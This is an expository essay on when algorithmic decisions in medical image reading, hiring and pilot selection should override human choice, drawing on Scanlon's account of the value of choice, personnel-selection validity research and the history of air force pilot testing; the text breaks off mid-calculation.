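# When better outcomes should override human choice in high-stakes decisions such as reading medical images and selecting pilots

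## Why it can matter who makes a choice

In moral philosophy, the value of choice refers to the reasons a person has to want an outcome to depend on how he or she chooses. Philosophers have used the idea to explain why consent matters and when a state may protect people from their own mistakes. It now also applies to decisions that software can take over from people. For example, a physician can read a scan herself or rely on software that reads such scans more accurately. She should rely on the software if all that matters is an accurate reading. But if it also matters that a physician makes the judgement, using the software involves a loss, and the more accurate reading has to be worth it. A manager choosing between applicants, an airline selecting pilots and a transplant service deciding who gets a donor liver all face the same question.

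In *Hiring, Algorithms, and Choice*, Bhargava and Assadi (2023) defended job interviews against algorithms that predict performance better. They took their account of the value of choice from the American moral philosopher T. M. Scanlon. In his Oxford lectures, *The Significance of Choice* (1986), Scanlon wanted to explain why it matters morally that a person chose something. He started from the claim that it is often good for a person if what happens depends on how she responds when she faces the alternatives under the right conditions. He credited the basic idea of his account to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Scanlon reworked the account in chapter 6 of *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) and returned to it in later essays and lectures.

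### Three reasons to want the choice

A diner who orders for herself usually gets a meal she likes better than one a stranger would pick for her. Her choice has instrumental value because making it herself raises the chance of a result she wants. Scanlon adds that this value is conditional on the chooser's state and circumstances, so a diner who is drunk, or who wants to impress the table, may order badly. The value is also relative to the other ways of making the decision. If a friend at the table knows the cuisine, the diner may have a better chance of a good meal when the friend orders. Her wish for a good meal, normally a reason to choose for herself, is then a reason to let the friend order.

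Representative value is the value an outcome has because it expresses the judgement, taste or attitudes of the person who chose it. Scanlon wants to choose his wife's anniversary present himself, although she would get something she likes more if she picked it. The present has a special meaning because it shows the time he spent on it and what he remembers of her tastes. He also wants to furnish his apartment and write his lectures himself, though he concedes that a decorator or a talented graduate student might do them better. Representative value can also be negative. If a friend and a stranger apply for the same job, Scanlon might prefer that the result not depend on him, so that nobody has to see it as his judgement of their merits or of how much loyalty matters.

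Now suppose the diner orders for herself after all, because letting her friend order would mean admitting publicly that she knows little about food. Her choice has symbolic value, which is the value of having a choice that others normally trust people in one's position to make. Losing such a choice reflects a judgement that a person is less competent than expected, and she can reasonably mind that even if she gets a better dinner.

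Scanlon does not claim that these three kinds of value are mutually exclusive or that the list is complete. What he called "demonstrative" value in 1986 became "representative" value in his 1998 book and "expressive" value in his lecture *Health Care and Responsibility* (2019). According to the lecture's handout, instrumental value depends on the conditions under which the person will choose, expressive value on the subject matter of the choice, and symbolic value on social conventions. So better software directly threatens only the instrumental value of choosing for oneself. It could still reduce symbolic value over time, because the convention that physicians read scans may not last once software reads them better.

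People also disagree about how much a given choice is worth. Scanlon writes that some drivers regard even a seat belt warning buzzer as a real loss of freedom, while he finds the loss trivial and prefers the constrained choice. He therefore thinks arguments about principles and institutions have to use "normalized" values, which are rough values assigned to whole categories of choice, rather than the exact value each individual would put on each choice.

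### When better results compete with choice

Scanlon comes closest to a rule for this when he discusses paternalism, the restriction of people's freedom for their own good. He thinks a paternalistic law is likely to seem justified under four conditions:

- people who make a certain choice are likely to suffer a very serious loss;
- the circumstances seriously weaken their ability to ward off that loss by choosing;
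- they give up very little representative value when they lose the choice;
- the tendency to choose wrongly is so widespread that the law does not treat any particular group as inferior.

These conditions weigh the value of choice against other things, and philosophers call considerations that are weighed in this way pro tanto reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* describes a reason for doing something as something that favours doing it or helps to justify it. A pro tanto reason favours an act to some extent, but weightier reasons can override it. For example, a promise to meet a friend for lunch is a pro tanto reason to go. If a child needs driving to hospital, the child comes first, but the promise still counts, which is why the friend is owed an apology. Bhargava and Assadi claim only a pro tanto reason for keeping interviews, and they allow that better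 results may matter more when selecting an airline pilot.

Scanlon and writers on algorithms use "instrumental value" in different ways. In Scanlon's account, the instrumental value of a choice belongs to choosing for oneself and is one of the reasons to keep the choice. When writers on algorithms say that instrumental value can override the value of choice, they mean the improvement in results, for the people affected, from relying on the algorithm instead of a human decider. "Outcome gain" is a clearer name for this improvement.

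The instrumental value of making a choice and the outcome gain from overriding it are closely connected, because Scanlon measures instrumental value against the available alternatives. If a physician wants only the right answer from a scan, and software gets it more often, then reading the scan herself has negative instrumental value compared with relying on the software. The outcome gain is that same difference with the sign reversed, so anyone weighing the case should count it only once. The two can differ when the decider has ends that the affected people do not share. For example, a manager may want a colleague whose company he enjoys, and choosing for himself may serve that end very well without benefiting the firm's customers.

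Scanlon argued that the demand to make outcomes depend on people's choices is independent of the demand to promote their welfare, and that people could reasonably set an especially high value on certain choices. He was answering the objection that if choice is just one good among others, a large enough gain in efficiency or safety would always justify overriding it. But he admitted that his account looks weaker where people want a choice only because it makes a bad result less likely. In his example, a town must dig up hazardous waste. Nobody there wants the opportunity to inhale the dust, so a warning is valuable only because it helps people avoid injury.

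The philosopher Voorhoeve, in *Scanlon on Substantive Responsibility*, compares two warning policies for the town. Under the first, everyone gets a standard warning, but it makes one impetuous woman curious, and she visits the site and ruins her lungs. Under the second, vivid warnings would keep even her at home, but they cost more and reach fewer people, and one man who hasn't heard of the danger is injured on his daily walk. Voorhoeve expects most people to give priority to protecting the man, since the woman could have avoided her injury and he could not. Scanlon can agree, because he values a warning by what it does for people in general. Voorhoeve objects that the officials can predict that the standard warning will not protect one of the residents, and they have no good excuse for ignoring this when they judge how well they have treated her. I find the objection hard to dismiss, and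 it also applies to medicine, where the case for software likewise rests on what happens in general.

### The one who decides and the one who bears the result

In most of Scanlon's examples, such as a diner choosing a meal or a tenant choosing furniture, the person who chooses also lives with the result. The same is true in his 2019 lecture on medicine, which deals with patients' informed consent and their responsibility for their own need for care. In its kidney example, a health service announces that people whose behaviour leads to kidney failure will have a weaker claim to a transplant. Scanlon thinks such a policy can be preferable to a lottery, because the people who may go without a kidney have the chance to avoid that loss by choosing differently.

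A radiologist is in a different position. She decides how to read the scan, but the patient lives with the missed tumour or the needless biopsy. She may well have her own reasons for wanting to read it. Scanlon says people like to see their knowledge, skill and powers of discrimination, among other things, at work in what they do, and if software takes over the reading, she may feel it as a judgement on her competence. But he also says that moral argument starts from the assumption that choosing what one wears and whom one lives with is very important, and that choosing what other people wear or eat is much less important. A radiologist's interest in using her skill on someone else's diagnosis seems to be of the less important kind.

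Scanlon's wider moral theory, contractualism, supports the same conclusion. He holds that an act is right if it accords with principles that no one could reasonably reject as a basis for general agreement. A patient whose cancer was missed because the radiologist preferred to rely on their own judgment would seem to have good reason to reject the principle that allowed this.

The anniversary present is a partial exception to the pattern, since the husband chooses and the wife receives. Presumably she also wants the present to come from him, so the worse present may still suit them both. Patients might also value a physician's reading as a sign of personal attention. We cannot tell from Scanlon's account whether they do, or how many missed cancers they would accept for it, because these are empirical questions.

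Walker's *Value of choice* considers medical decisions from the patient's side. A patient who thinks that her doctor judges better and has her interests at heart should, on instrumental grounds, prefer to leave the choice to the doctor. The same reasoning gives her grounds to prefer the more accurate software. But Walker's main concern is symbolic value. Staff who deny a patient a choice that they would give to others show that they regard her as less competent or less important. She needs a genuine opportunity to choose, but she loses nothing if she asks her doctor or her daughter to decide instead. Refusing to offer her an ineffective treatment does not demean her either, because it implies nothing about her competence.

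Patients do not normally read their own scans, so they lose no opportunity to choose under delegation, in which the software's answer stands without a human judging the case. Whether to accept treatment afterwards is a different choice, and Walker's argument applies fully to it.

People sometimes want a physician to decide so that somebody can take the blame for a mistake, but this reason is separate from the value of choice. In *Morality and Responsibility*, Scanlon (2025) puts the value of choice under "substantive responsibility", which concerns such things as giving consent and taking on obligations, and treats the conditions for blame as a distinct subject.

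### How to score a reader of scans

We have to measure a gain in outcomes before we can weigh it. The table below uses invented round numbers for 1,000 people screened for a cancer. A single reader, either a radiologist or software, flags or clears each scan, and everyone with a flagged scan comes back for further tests.

| | Scan flagged | Scan cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has cancer | 8 | 2 | 10 |
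| Does not have cancer | 40 | 950 | 990 |
| Total | 48 | 952 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the reader flags, here 8 out of 10, or 80%. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the reader clears, here 950 out of 990, or about 96%. The recall rate is the share of all screened people who are called back for further tests, here 48 out of 1,000, or 4.8%. Only 8 of those 48 have cancer. Most people who attend screening don't have the disease, so small changes in specificity affect many people. If specificity drops by one percentage point, about ten more healthy people get a worrying letter, while a drop of ten points in sensitivity means one more missed cancer.

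The two people with missed cancers are told their scans are clear. If a doctor diagnoses one of them before the next screening is due, that is called an interval cancer. Researchers cannot do full diagnostic tests on everyone whose scan looked clear, so they count interval cancers as one way to find out what the readers missed. The count is an imperfect measure of mistakes because some tumours grow quickly and were not visible on the day of the scan.

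European breast screening usually uses double reading, in which two radiologists read each mammogram (an X-ray image of the breast) and a discussion or a third reader can settle disagreements. If the second radiologist spots one of the two cancers that the first one missed, and the recall goes ahead, sensitivity rises to 90%. This requires 2,000 readings for 1,000 people. Software that outperforms a single radiologist may therefore still do worse than the double reading it would replace.

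Two readers with equal scores can also miss different patients. If each finds 8 of the same 10 cancers but they miss different ones, replacing one reader with the other leaves sensitivity unchanged, but some patients gain and others lose. This applies Voorhoeve's worry about averages to medicine.

Software of this kind typically gives each scan a score and flags those above a threshold as needing attention. Suppose a hospital lowers the threshold, and the software that produced the table now flags 9 of the 10 cancers and 90 of the 990 healthy people. Sensitivity rises to 90%, specificity falls to about 91%, and the recall rate roughly doubles to 9.9%. The hospital finds one more cancer and calls back 50 more healthy people. The software is no better or worse than before, and somebody still has to decide whether finding the extra cancer justifies the extra recalls.

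## Hiring a colleague, and the exception for high stakes

Employers usually defend job interviews as a way to predict how well applicants will perform and fit in. Bhargava and Assadi think this defence fails. In the surveys they cite, American employers spend about $4,000 to fill an ordinary post and about $15,000 to fill an executive one, and a substantial part of that goes on interviewing. Yet only about one in three US companies reports checking whether the people it hires turn out well. The argument for keeping interviews all the same has six steps:

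1. Employers justify interviews as predictions of performance and fit.
2. Interviews predict both badly.
3. Algorithms predict them no worse than people do, and sometimes better.
4. If prediction were the only purpose of interviews, employers would have no good reason to go on with them.
5. Choosing one's colleagues also has representative and symbolic value, and neither depends on choosing well.
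6. Employers therefore have a pro tanto reason to keep the choice in human hands, however accurate algorithms become.

Bhargava and Assadi defend algorithms only for the sake of argument. They know the complaints about biased and opaque hiring software, but want a reason for human choice that would hold even if engineers fixed all those faults. Bhargava repeated the point in George Washington University's *The Role of AI in the Workplace* (2024), where he conceded that managers' gut instincts are often no better than the software.

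### How well interviews predict

Psychologists judge a selection method by its validity, which is the correlation between people's scores on it and their performance in the job. A validity of 0 means the scores don't predict performance, and a validity of 1 would mean they predict it perfectly. In an unstructured interview, the interviewer decides what to ask and forms an overall impression. Structured interviews use the same questions for every applicant, and the interviewer scores each answer against criteria set in advance.

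Bhargava and Assadi take their validities from a 1998 summary by the psychologists Schmidt and Hunter, who put structured interviews at about 0.51 and unstructured ones at about 0.38. Squaring a validity gives the share of the variation in performance that goes with the score, so these figures mean about 26% and 14%. The figure for unstructured interviews was awkward for the argument because it hardly showed that they were useless. It was slightly higher than the summary's figure for assessment centres (0.37), which are sets of job simulations.

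Later work has changed both numbers. In *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argued that psychologists had overestimated the validity of many selection methods for decades because of a mistake in a statistical correction. Suppose a firm tests applicants, hires the top half and later compares their scores with their performance. Because the low scorers are missing, the correlation between scores and performance is weaker among those hired than it would be among all applicants. Researchers call this range restriction and correct the validity upwards. Sackett and colleagues calculate that, in this example, the spread of scores among those hired is 60% of the spread among all applicants, and the correction raises the observed validity by 67%.

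In about 80% of studies, however, researchers test people who already have the job and were hired by some other method. The spread of their scores has barely shrunk, so the right correction is generally below 10%. Earlier analysts applied the large correction from studies of applicants to studies of existing employees as well. For example, a hypothetical observed validity of 0.25 would become 0.42 with the large correction and less than 0.28 with the small one.

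*Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) sets the old and new estimates side by side. The table gives some of them, and its last column shows the validity that a method should exceed in about nine settings out of ten.

| Selection method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Standard deviation across settings | Exceeded in about 90% of settings |
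|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Work sample test | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| General mental ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.16 | −0.01 |
| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.11 | −0.07 |

By 2023 a newer estimate for mental ability tests was lower still (0.23), but Sackett and colleagues listed no newer estimate for interviews. Some critics, concerned mainly with mental ability tests, object that leaving out a correction when its size is unknown is a subjective decision that lowers the estimates.

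The revision supports Bhargava and Assadi's argument about unstructured interviews. A validity of 0.19 means that interview ratings account for less than 4% of the variation in performance, and in roughly one setting in ten the interview is no help or slightly worse than none. Some of their other evidence also supports the argument but is weaker. In a 1981 study, 24 applicants whom Yale's medical school had accepted after an interview, but who went to other schools, did no better there than 27 whom Yale had rejected. With groups that small, the study was likely to detect only a large difference.

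Structured interviews, by contrast, now have the highest average validity of all the methods in the comparison. Bhargava and Assadi reply that few firms use them, that they tend to slide back into ordinary conversation, and that interviewers use them to confirm what they already think. Those are fair points about practice, and the wide spread in validity across settings suggests that the quality of the interview matters a great deal. But an employer that wants better predictions could run better interviews instead of turning to software.

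It could also feed the interview score into a formula along with test results. Sackett and colleagues found an average validity of 0.47 across all combinations of five common methods, including structured interviews. Under such a formula, managers would still interview applicants but would no longer choose between them. So the value that Bhargava and Assadi want to protect lies in the choosing, and the interview is only the most common way of doing it. They accept this late in the paper, saying that their argument doesn't favor interviews, tests or work samples as long as a person makes the choice.

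### Software in place of résumé screeners

None of these validities compares an interview with modern hiring software. The simplest algorithm that Bhargava and Assadi describe is a weighted sum,

P = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ,

where P is predicted performance, each c is a cue such as education or past performance, and each w is a weight that analysts estimate from past data. Even this formula predicts better than people do overall, partly because it treats the same cues in the same way every time.

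One of their main sources on machine learning is a field experiment by the economist Bo Cowgill at a large company that was hiring software engineers (*Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, 2020). The company trained software on four years of past applications to predict which applicants would get a job offer. The software then scored about 40,000 new applications and flagged some 800 that had at least a 10% chance of an offer. Half of the flagged applicants, chosen at random, automatically got an interview, while the company's human résumé screeners reviewed the other half as usual. Neither the applicants nor the interviewers knew about the experiment.

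The screeners would have rejected roughly 30% of the applicants whom the software flagged. These applicants passed their interviews 37% of the time and were 14% more likely to pass than applicants whom the software and the screeners both liked. They were also more likely to accept an offer, by 18% according to the abstract and about 15% according to the main text. Once hired, they were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive. Many came from less prestigious colleges or had no referral from an employee. Interviewers also rated the software's picks higher on leadership and cultural fit, which people often claim to judge better than machines.

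Cowgill attributes the result to the screeners' inconsistency. They were biased against unusual applicants but occasionally let one through, and the software could learn from how those people did. If the screeners had rejected every applicant of a certain kind, the data would have contained no successes of that kind, and the software would have copied the bias. A firm that hands all its screening to software may therefore lose the unexpected results that the next version could learn from. That is a reason to keep some variation in who gets an interview, though Cowgill notes that deliberate random trials provide it more efficiently than human inconsistency does.

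The experiment is good evidence that software can improve a shortlist. Bhargava and Assadi need the broader claim that software would choose colleagues better than the people who will work with them, which has much less support. The software outperformed recruiters who were reading résumés, but people still conducted every interview and decided who got an offer. Nobody tested whether the software could choose better than those interviewers. The 2020 text is also an unfinished draft about one job at one location, with some comparison figures blank. It measures productivity by lines of code added and deleted, which Cowgill himself calls a rudimentary metric.

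### What a manager gives up

In the moral part of their argument, Bhargava and Assadi think that even if an algorithm were better at predicting whom we should date, whom we should befriend or which university we should attend, we would lose something by deferring to it, because the result would no longer express our own judgement and attitudes. They say the same about choosing colleagues, with whom people collaborate and sometimes form friendships. The choice also has symbolic value where members of an organisation normally have a say in who joins them.

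An anonymous reviewer objected that most employees have no part in hiring and don't seem to find this demeaning. Bhargava and Assadi grant this, but reply that symbolic value depends on workplace or industry norms, and that researchers would have to find out where those norms are strong. They also accept that a firm loses the same value when it defers to an outside recruitment agency as when it defers to an algorithm. Few people seem to think hiring through an agency is much of a moral loss, so it is hard to see why using an algorithm should bother them more on this ground.

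Representative value has a different problem: a choice has it partly because it expresses the chooser's tastes, and in hiring those tastes can be a source of bias. As evidence of bias, Bhargava and Assadi cite a study of elite professional services firms in which the sociologist Lauren Rivera found that employers often looked for people who shared their leisure pursuits and their style of presenting themselves. Yet an interviewer who picks a fellow sailor has clearly expressed his own tastes. If expressing tastes should count for nothing in hiring, only the value of exercising one's judgement about things that matter for the work remains.

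Structured interviews leave less room even for that, because the interviewer works from a script and a scoring sheet. An employer that switches from unstructured to structured interviews therefore gains accuracy but probably loses some representative value, even if it buys no software. Bhargava and Assadi's account implies this trade-off, but they do not discuss it.

They do say that representative value can count against choosing, as in Scanlon's example of a friend who applies for a job. They extend this to conflicts of interest in general. A manager with such a conflict has a reason to let an algorithm decide even if it predicts no better than he does.

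### The pilot and the physician

Near the end of their argument, Bhargava and Assadi clarify that interviews may sometimes cost a firm too much. They also allow that finding the right person may sometimes be "far too weighty" to leave to a human if an algorithm would choose more effectively, such as when selecting an airline pilot. Even then, they think a firm that gives up interviewing may lose something of representative or symbolic value.

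The physician example in footnote 21 comes from an anonymous reviewer. The physician can interpret medical images herself or rely on an algorithm that gives better results for patients. Bhargava and Assadi reply that their view does not rule out that she should rely on the algorithm. They say the good or bad at stake may be so weighty that the instrumental value of relying on it, which the previous section called the outcome gain, "swamps the various values of choice".

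Bhargava and Assadi don't explain in either passage how weighty the stakes must be for the exception to apply. They also don't distinguish the seriousness of a mistake from the size of the algorithm's advantage. The pilot example is about how much depends on choosing the right person, but a few lines later they discuss algorithms that are "vastly superior". Software might be only slightly better than a radiologist at spotting a deadly cancer, or vastly better than a shop manager at predicting which sales assistants will stay for a year. It is unclear whether the exception covers either case.

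### What "swamps" could mean

The word might describe simple weighing, in which the physician should rely on the software because the gain in outcomes outweighs the value of choosing. This reading fits the rest of the paper, which claims only a pro tanto reason for human choice. It also gives sensible answers about managers. Someone who will share a small office with the new colleague for years might reasonably accept a somewhat less productive one to make the choice himself. Choosing has much less value for a recruiter who fills hundreds of posts with people she will never meet.

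Weighing gives the wrong answer in the physician's case when many small values add up. Suppose software would find one more cancer in every 100,000 scans than radiologists do, with no extra false alarms. If each reading is worth a little to the radiologist who makes it, the total over 100,000 readings could exceed the value of finding that one cancer early. But it would be outrageous to tell the patient that her diagnosis came late because many radiologists had found some satisfaction in their work. A defender of weighing could say that a radiologist's satisfaction counts for almost nothing here. That may be right, but it needs a reason that weighing itself doesn't provide.

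Alternatively, "swamps" could refer to a threshold of stakes. Once a mistake can kill or seriously injure someone, the value of choice would no longer count, and the better method would have to be used, however small its advantage. The wording about the pilot suggests something like this. The radiologist would have to let better software read cancer scans, but she could still read X-rays of broken toes. Most managers could still choose whom to hire, because a bad hire in an ordinary office rarely causes grave harm.

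Police chiefs might not keep their choice of whom to hire. Bhargava and Assadi cite an estimate by Chalfin and colleagues that hiring police officers by machine learning would reduce shootings and complaints of abuse by 4.8% compared with the existing ranking system. Police officers depend heavily on their colleagues, so they presumably have a strong interest in choosing them. A rule that puts outcomes first above a certain level of stakes would still override that interest, and many people would agree with the result.

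It is hard to say where the threshold lies. A delivery driver can kill someone too, so if any risk of death is enough, the exception covers a large part of the labour market. If only substantial risks count, we have to multiply the harm by its probability and compare the result with the value of choice. We are then weighing outcomes against choice again, with more weight on death and injury. Stakes also cannot be all that matters. If software could match rock climbers with safer partners than they pick for themselves, the choice would still seem to be theirs, even though their lives depend on it.

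The climbers differ from the physician because they will bear the result themselves. This suggests a third meaning, that a professional's wish to choose counts for little against the claims of the person who has to live with the outcome. Bhargava and Assadi do not say this, but it may be why the physician's case seems so easy. The idea also fits Scanlon's contractualism, which tests a principle by whether anyone could reasonably reject it. A natural way to apply that test is to compare complaints person by person, without adding up small complaints from many people.

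On that approach, the 100,000 readings are no longer a problem, because the patient whose cancer the radiologist missed has a serious complaint and no radiologist has a comparable one about a single scan. The comparison changes if we make it before the screening, when each patient faces an extra risk of only 1 in 100,000 and so her complaint is also small. Voorhoeve's objection to Scanlon, that officials cannot ignore a harm they can predict, is a reason to give weight to the patient who will actually be harmed.

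A fair comparison also has to include the radiologist's whole career. A rule that always prefers the software could take away most of the skilled work she trained for, which is a much bigger complaint than losing one scan. But that complaint is mostly about her livelihood and prospects, which her employer can at least partly address with other work or retraining, while a late cancer diagnosis is far harder to put right.

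The manager is in a stronger position because he has to work with the person he hires. The firm's owners may lose some output if he chooses less well than the software would, but they could reasonably accept that to let teams choose their members. Customers are affected too, but if a café manager hires a slightly slower barista, a longer wait for coffee is a weak complaint against someone who will spend all day with the new colleague. So whether effects on other people justify overriding a choice depends partly on how much those people stand to lose and how likely the loss is.

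The manager will find rejected applicants the hardest to answer. In Cowgill's experiment, the company had no fixed number of openings and made an offer to anyone who passed the interviews. So an applicant whom a screener wrongly rejected lost a job that would not have gone to anyone else. Her complaint is much stronger than the screener's interest in using his own judgement on a stranger's résumé. When there is only one post, someone will be disappointed whatever the method, but the best applicant can still object if she lost because another candidate shared the interviewer's hobbies.

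Comparing complaints in this way gives the most plausible account of "swamps". It explains why the physician should give way, and does so without setting a fixed threshold or adding up small satisfactions. But it weakens the case for human hiring more than Bhargava and Assadi seem to expect. They argue from what the people doing the hiring would lose, and leave what firms owe to applicants for future research.

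### Software that screens and people who decide

For firms that care more about results than about the value of choice, Bhargava and Assadi suggest a compromise in which an algorithm does the initial screening and a member of the organisation makes the final decision. But they cast doubt on this in a footnote, warning that people who follow an algorithm in some cases and override it in others lose much of its benefit, even when they feel sure that a case is special.

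How much a firm loses by letting a manager choose from a shortlist should depend on the list's length. Suppose software rates the predicted performance of 200 applicants on a 100-point scale, and the top five score between 86 and 90. A manager who picks freely among those five loses at most four points. If the shortlist includes the top 60, and the lowest of them scores 55, he could lose 35. A short shortlist therefore keeps most of the improvement in predicted performance that the software offers. The manager still chooses the person he will work with, though from fewer candidates, and Bhargava and Assadi hold that the value of choice doesn't simply grow with the number of options.

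Cowgill's company used something close to this arrangement. Software picked some of the applicants for interview, and people then decided whom to hire. It may be important that the interviewers did not know whether software or a person had picked each applicant. In another part of the experiment, Cowgill told résumé screeners that the software had recommended an applicant and asked whether they agreed. They agreed in 85% of cases, leaving aside applicants who had withdrawn, while screeners who didn't know the software's answer agreed in only 60%. The informed screeners' ratings also didn't help predict who would pass the interview beyond what the software's score already predicted. A manager who sees the scores may end up endorsing the software's favourite and using little of his own judgement. Hiding the scores within the shortlist would protect the value of choice better but lose some accuracy.

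Many firms already leave the first stage to software. Analysis Group's *The Hiring Revolution* cites a World Economic Forum report that more than 90% of companies use some form of algorithmic screening for the initial review of candidates. Software is also moving into the interview, the stage that the compromise reserves for people. *A Brave New World of Hiring*, by Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), reports that firms are replacing face-to-face interviews with online ones in which applicants submit answers without meeting an interviewer, and that firms widely use AI to assess those answers. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* reports that some applicants have to choose between a human interviewer and an AI agent. Bhargava and Assadi point out that applicants use interviews to learn about their prospective colleagues and the workplace culture. An applicant who answers questions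 on a platform has much less chance to do that, and she has to decide whether to take the job without having met the people she would work with.

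## Selecting pilots by test score

Bhargava and Assadi's example of the airline pilot is a good exception only if a formula chooses pilots better than people do. Air forces have scored candidates by formula since the Second World War, and they know which of those candidates finished training.

Before the war, the US Army's air arm relied on school records and personal judgement to select pilots. According to the Army Air Forces' *Stanines*, a booklet by the service's wartime psychologists, applicants needed two years of college, a strict physical examination and a long interview with a flight surgeon or medical examiner. That was enough when the service produced 3,505 pilots between 1923 and 1939, but during the war it sent about 250,000 men into pilot training.

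The psychologists, who were part of the Aviation Psychology Program, replaced the college requirement with tests. About 650,000 men passed a written qualifying examination, and most then took some 20 further tests. Roughly 14 were on paper and covered topics such as mechanical principles, reading dials and knowledge of aviation. The other six used apparatus, such as a set of rudder controls, to measure coordination and reaction speed.

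### How the stanine worked

The psychologists then combined each man's 20 results into a weighted average, so that a very good result on one test could make up for a poor result on another. They chose this over having an officer form an overall judgement of each man's results, or setting a pass mark on every test and rejecting anyone who missed one. They based the weights on the training records of earlier cadets. Mathematics tests, for example, were little use for predicting who would become a pilot but very useful for choosing navigators, so each man got a separate average for each job.

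They converted each average to a nine-point scale called the stanine, short for "standard nine". The lowest 4% of men got a 1 and the next 7% a 2. The shares rose to 20% at the middle score of 5 and fell back to 4% at 9. By June 1945 a man needed at least a 7 to train as a pilot, navigator or bombardier.

The men's wishes counted too. Each cadet ranked the three jobs and stated how far the tests should decide his assignment. Of about 200,000 cadets, 40% were willing to take the job for which they had the most aptitude, or at least to do so if their aptitude for it was much greater. Another 52% wanted their first choice unless they were likely to fail at it, and only 8% wanted it whatever the tests showed. Some may have given the answer they thought the army wanted. Still, the figures fit Scanlon's point that the instrumental value of a choice depends on the alternatives, since few of these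 men wanted a job they would probably fail at.

### Trainees admitted whatever they scored

In primary training, the first stage of flying instruction, 4 in 100 men with a stanine of 9 failed, compared with 77 in 100 men with a stanine of 1, according to Army Air Forces records. The stanine seemed to predict very well, but these figures could not show for certain how an ordinary group of applicants would have done without any selection. The service was turning away more and more low scorers, and the low scorers in the comparison had mostly entered early in 1943.

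In May 1943 the psychologists proposed to find out by admitting about 1,000 applicants regardless of their scores. Some regular officers objected that the tests seemed to be working and that looking for serious defects in them was unwise. Others thought such research should be done in peacetime. The psychologists won approval in June, and examining boards across the country recruited the men. Everyone in the group had to pass the physical examination and took all the tests. The men then joined ordinary classes, and nothing in their orders or service records identified them to the schools or showed their scores.

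Of the 1,143 men who entered, 265 qualified as pilots. The table counts everyone else as a failure, including men who left for medical or administrative reasons.

| Pilot stanine | Entered training | Qualified as pilots | Failed to qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 442 | 16 | 96% |
| 4 to 6 | 502 | 136 | 73% |
| 7 to 9 | 199 | 113 | 43% |
| All | 1,143 | 265 | 77% |

Nobody with a stanine of 1 qualified. If the service had taken 100 of these applicants at random, about 23 would have become pilots, compared with about 57 of 100 applicants with a stanine of 7 or more. The correlation between stanine and success was 0.66. This is an estimated correlation with an underlying level of performance, which is higher than a plain correlation with passing or failing. Even so, few selection methods in any field have done as well.

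The experiment also tested human judgement on a small scale. A psychologist studied 31 men whose stanines had been badly wrong: 15 who had failed with an 8 or 9, and 16 who had qualified with a 2 or 3. He concluded that emotional maturity and motivation explained most of the surprises. Flight surgeons had interviewed all these men for half an hour to judge those qualities, but had rated only one of the 15 who failed as unsatisfactory, along with four of the 16 who succeeded. Across the whole group, the interview rating had some predictive value. But it didn't help with the men whose results the formula had predicted wrongly, where an interviewer would be most useful.

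### The present American system

The US Air Force has used the Pilot Candidate Selection Method (PCSM) since 1993. Trent and Aguilar (2020), in *Validation of the Pilot Candidate Selection Method (PCSM)*, describe a weighted formula with three inputs:

- the pilot section of the Air Force's written test for officers, which covers reading instruments and tables, knowledge of aviation and mathematics;
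- several scores from a computer test, in which candidates track a moving aeroplane with a joystick and rudder pedals and work out the position of a drone from landmarks;
- a code from 0 to 9 for hours already flown.

The result is a percentile from 1 to 99. The Air Force sets the weights to best predict who will complete initial and primary flying training. Trent and Aguilar checked the score against the records of 888 trainees on crewed aircraft and 449 on remotely piloted ones, and found that it was still the best available predictor of completing primary training. They also cite an earlier study in which the written pilot section alone correlated 0.31 with completion and 0.34 with final grades.

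People still make the selection. A candidate needs at least 25 on the written pilot section and 10 on the PCSM, which are low bars on a percentile scale. BaseOps' *More Flight Hours = Higher PCSM*, a page on an unofficial website for military pilots, says that a selection board then receives the PCSM score along with other information about the "whole person". So the formula rules out only the weakest candidates and leaves the board with a very long shortlist, in the previous section's terms. A board that gave the score little weight could lose much of the formula's benefit.

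People also decide what goes into the formula. The wartime psychologists at first added two or three points to the stanine of a man who had already flown solo, but dropped the bonus when better tests of interest and knowledge made it redundant. The current formula rewards flying hours, and in 2020 researchers confirmed that the hours predict success in training. In Air Force Times' *Air Force confirms effectiveness of a pilot selection tool* (2020), Lieutenant Colonel Steven Dillenburger pointed out that flying hours can be hard to get, depending on a candidate's social and economic background. Of two equally able candidates, the one whose parents paid for lessons will score higher. The Air Force has to judge whether a better prediction justifies that advantage.

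The Air Force faces a similar choice over other groups. Trent and Aguilar estimate that if it selected on the PCSM alone, women would be selected at 80% of the men's rate, and candidates from racial minorities at 72% of the majority's. Under American testing practice, an organisation with a ratio below 80% is expected to show that its test is valid and relevant to the job and that it has considered alternatives. Trent and Aguilar tried a multitasking test that produced smaller differences between groups, but formulas that replaced existing parts with it predicted less accurately. The Air Force has also made retakes easier. Joint Base San Antonio announced that candidates could use their highest results on the written test instead of their latest, and take the computer test up to three times.

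Other researchers have applied machine learning to the same problem. Jenkins, Caballero and Hill (2022), in *Predicting success in United States Air Force pilot training*, set out to build a program that sorts candidates into likely successes and likely failures. *Responsible Machine Learning for United States Air Force Pilot Candidate Selection* proposes a system that advises selectors and lets them trace how it reaches a prediction. *Attrition Risk and Aircraft Suitability Prediction in U.S. Navy Pilot Training* (2023) extends the approach to the Navy, where the scores instructors give early in training can help predict who will drop out later.

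These models may select pilots better than the PCSM, but a high F1 score does not prove that they do. Interpretable models trained on Air Force records have reached an F1 score of 0.93, with the PCSM as the strongest predictor. F1 combines the share of predicted successes who do succeed with the share of actual successes whom the model predicted. If 87 of every 100 trainees finish, a program that predicts success for everyone is right 87% of the time and identifies every trainee who finishes, so its F1 is 2 × 0.87 × 1 / (0.87 + 1), which is also 0.93.

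### How many more trainees finish

Suppose 200 people apply for 100 training places, and half of the applicants would finish if the air force trained them all. A lottery would give 50 graduates. If the air force ranks the applicants by a method with validity r and takes the better half, the expected share of trainees who finish is

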